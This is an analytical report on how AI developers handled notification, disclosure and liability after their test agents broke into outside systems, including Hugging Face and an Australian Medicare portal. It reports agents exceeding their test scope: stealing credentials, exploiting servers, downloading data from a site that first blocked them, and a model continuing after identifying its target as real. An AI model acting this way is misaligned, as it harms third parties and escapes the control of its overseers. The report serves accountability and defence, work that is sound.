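A developer with incomplete evidence can warn the victim at once or investigate further. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the break-in is real, *h* is the average harm for each day that the victim doesn't know, *d* is the number of days needed to confirm it, and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. Waiting costs *phd* on average. Warning at once costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Warning at once is therefore better when:

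p > C / (C + hd)

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that a false alarm costs $2,000 and that a real victim loses $1,000 for each day it doesn't know about the incident.

| Time needed to confirm | Warn at once if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 89% |
| 3 days | 40% |
| 26 days | 7% |

If a developer can confirm or rule out its suspicion in an afternoon, it should usually do so before warning anyone, but if it expects that to take weeks, even a modest suspicion justifies a warning. The model is crude, because a thief may use a password immediately or never, and because when a developer sends many false alarms, each one does more harm than the last. But it shows that developers should limit how long they wait to be sure.

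The best example of an early warning is OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 20 July, which asked the company to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in its agents' files that day. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the break-in, but exposed credentials need replacing whether or not anyone has used them. Hugging Face's reply then supplied the evidence that linked the two investigations. A developer that waits for confirmation before contacting a victim may be waiting for evidence that only the victim has.

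Anthropic's three-day gap is harder to judge. The company stopped its own tests on suspicion alone, but it identified the three incidents on a Friday and didn't notify the organisations until Monday. It doesn't explain why, and may have spent the weekend working out whom to contact.

Three days is short compared with the 12 to 16 weeks that had passed since the earliest incident. But by Friday Anthropic knew that its models had taken credentials from companies that might not have changed them. It could have sent those companies a short message that evening with very little effort, though they might not have read it until Monday.

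In the Australian case, part of the 84-day delay came from OpenAI waiting for a complete account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own statement, OpenAI found the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, and took nearly four more weeks to tell Services Australia. OpenAI said it had planned to finish investigating and then explain everything in detail, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings before then.

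The email of 10 September included a few facts the agency could have used in August. The model had found a way to make the server run instructions through the public reporting interface without a password, and OpenAI named an affected page. The agency could have closed that page while OpenAI worked out the rest. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly.

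OpenAI sent the warning to a public Services Australia inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd, 12 days after the email and 96 days after the break-in. Services Australia was responsible for most of that 12-day delay, but OpenAI could have phoned, or written to the national cyber agency as well.

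A reasonable rule would be for developers to warn recipients as soon as they could act on the information, and to say what is still uncertain. A warning may have to wait if police ask for a short delay or the developer does not yet know who the victim is. The choice of channel also matters while an agent is active. By 12 July OpenAI's agents held working tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system and might have been able to read a warning that staff discussed there, so a phone call would have been safer.

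### What developers have given, and what they have promised

Among victims of OpenAI's agents whose treatment is public, Hugging Face received the most help. In its 21 July announcement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said it had worked with Hugging Face on the forensics and contributed to the timeline Hugging Face published. It also added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI helped JFrog, which makes the faulty package store, reproduce the flaws and check the fixes.

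OpenAI also said that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the July attack, and that it would "continue to notify service owners directly". If an account belongs to someone other than the service owner, that person may hear nothing unless the service passes the message on.

Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular, a contractor, had run the test environment. Anthropic was referring to its testing process and did not offer to pay anyone's costs.

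Both companies kept evidence. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package store and encrypted, rather than deleted, the research model that did most of the damage. Anthropic could find its April incident in July only because it still had the transcripts. But preserving evidence can conflict with a victim's other interests. OpenAI's agents downloaded a 731 MB private file from a Hugging Face user's account into OpenAI's own environment, and the owner may well want every copy deleted. Keeping a sealed copy that only investigators can open would be a sensible compromise.

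Some public accounts are more useful to other defenders than others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all prose, with no code and without the prompt that the agents received. Hugging Face's shorter account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. Defenders can search their logs for a distinctive line of code, which a prose summary doesn't give them. A table in OpenAI's report names two administrator accounts that the agents created on OpenAI's own server, but those names are of little use elsewhere. Publishing working attack code would also help criminals, at least until other companies had installed the fixes.

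On 16 September OpenAI set up a voluntary system for publishing such incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By mid-October Forlini counted 19 incidents on the disclosure page, the earliest from January. Four were new that week. All four had happened in June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. OpenAI did not name the government, so readers could not tell from the report whether the site belonged to theirs.

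OpenAI also promised in its August report to "clarify decision rights" for pausing tests, isolating systems and "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". This addresses a real problem, because a security team can know about a victim while everyone assumes that somebody else will decide whether to notify the victim. But the report does not name the person who will decide or set a time limit, and "where appropriate" would allow OpenAI to tell nobody. OpenAI already knew about the Medicare portal when it published the plan on 26 August, but Services Australia waited another 15 days to be told.

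### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have put the most public legal pressure on OpenAI. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to the company's chief executive. They said OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it could control them.

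The list covers 11 categories of records, including earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents and staff complaints about safety. The attorneys general warned that courts could sanction OpenAI for failing to keep the records. They did not ask OpenAI to notify or compensate anyone, but their demand could help victims, who would need the same records to bring their own claims.

California sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight. It makes two legal claims:

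- Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, it alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure, closely monitored tests.
- Under public nuisance law, it alleges that the tests threaten rights that the whole community shares, since a future escape could reach any connected computer.

The foreseeability argument looks strong for July, because OpenAI staff had seen agents misuse the package store in June and let the run continue. The nuisance claim is harder to make because most of the known harm fell on particular organisations, so the state has to persuade the court that the danger to everyone else is serious enough to count as a nuisance.

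Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants orders to stop the practices and remove the danger, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. For both defendants together, it would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against each, but $5 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers.

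Victims would probably receive little of this money. Penalties go to public bodies, and restitution under this law returns money or property that a defendant obtained unfairly, so it does not ordinarily cover what a third party spent repairing servers. The state argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, but a win would mostly reduce their future costs.

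The suit may help victims more by forcing disclosure. According to the state, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the rest may have stayed inside OpenAI's network, so it is unclear how many outside organisations are unknowingly affected.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents. Some of those communications may be notices to victims, in which case OpenAI has warned more organisations than is publicly known. Protecting victims' identities is a fair reason to redact a public document, but a weaker reason to withhold details from an investigator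 who can keep them confidential.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta did have incidents too, which is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether it misled the public or held back information.

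The state alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says in its report that an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. A company that finds a problem itself can defend its monitoring somewhat better than one that hears about it from the victim.

### Crimes and lawsuits without an intruder who meant it

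Laws against hacking usually require a guilty state of mind. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to attack test systems, which they were entitled to do. On the published facts, prosecutors would struggle to show that any employee meant an agent to enter the systems of Hugging Face or the companies in Anthropic's tests.

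It is hard to use the agent's own reasoning to show that the company intended the access. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and carried on, which would be damaging evidence against a human hacker. But a model is not a legal person, and no established rule treats its reasoning as the intent of the company that runs it. If staff know that an agent is inside a stranger's system and let it continue, however, they can no longer say that nobody intended the access.

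Victims can also sue under the American statute, but they usually need to have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They would face the same problem of intent, and the statute bars claims for negligent software design. A victim could argue that the developer was negligent in how it ran the test, but would still have to show intentional access.

An ordinary negligence claim is more promising because it needs no intent. The victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and so caused the damage. Anthropic has conceded that checking the internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live could have helped, and a claimant would quote that. Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's June alert in a similar way if it brought a claim.

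The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim is that many American courts refuse to make a careless stranger pay for financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face's costs were mainly staff time, outside forensic specialists and rebuilding servers, and courts disagree about when damage to data counts as damage to property. A victim with a weak password might also recover less because it was partly at fault. Depending on the terms, Hugging Face might do better under its contract with OpenAI, which was its customer.

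OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports describe several kinds of help to affected organisations but mention no payment. Settlements are often confidential, so some victims may have been paid. Smaller victims have little reason to sue. If DseWiki's operator spent 20 hours cleaning up and valued the time at $50 an hour, the loss would be $1,000, which might not cover a lawyer's initial review of the case. A developer could offer to cover reasonable cleanup costs without admitting fault. This would cost little for incidents of that size and would spare both sides a legal dispute.

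### People who respond without being victims

Moderators, registry staff and volunteers also spend time responding to other people's agents. They have a weaker claim to compensation than someone whose database an agent copied, but a developer can at least tell them what they were dealing with. AISI told Demir, the student who exposed its agent on GitHub, but OpenAI had not told DseWiki's host by early September. An explanation lets people stop looking for a criminal and check whether they missed anything.

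AI companies may also owe something to defenders who use their models. When Hugging Face began analysing the July attack, it sent its logs to leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands and working exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own servers. This also kept the attack data, and the passwords in it, inside the company.

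Hugging Face could do this because it had the hardware and the expertise. A small firm might have neither. AI tools did not refuse every request for help that summer, and Claude gave Demir a second opinion on the agent's code. But Demir was asking about one suspicious change, while Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events from a live intrusion, which a filter could easily misclassify as preparation for an attack.

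Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures, and there is a serious case for filters because a record of an attack contains the attack itself. A criminal could paste a failed exploit into something that looks like a log, claim to be investigating a break-in and ask why the last step didn't work. If a filter allowed the request because of that claim, the model would help the criminal repair the exploit.

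OpenAI's answer is to vet defenders through its trusted access programme. By 21 July it had admitted Hugging Face and invited other defenders to apply. Hugging Face was admitted after it had contained the attack and begun its analysis with another model. A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for its application to be approved, so defenders would need approval in advance.

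Approving defenders to use less restricted models also creates credentials that intruders can steal. In July the agents took credentials for many of Hugging Face's systems. If a key to a less restricted model had been among them, the intruders would have gained the defender's privileges. Providers could limit this risk by tying access to a company's own network and letting it expire quickly. They could also let a model list the accounts an intruder touched or extract indicators of compromise, but not improve the attack code. This distinction is imperfect, since explaining how an exploit works teaches part of how to use it. But attackers can download open models too, so strict filters on hosted ones give less protection than they seem to.

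Identity checks are much easier when the developer's own agent caused the break-in, because the developer already knows that the recipient of its warning is a real victim. The developer could offer temporary access to a suitable model along with the warning.
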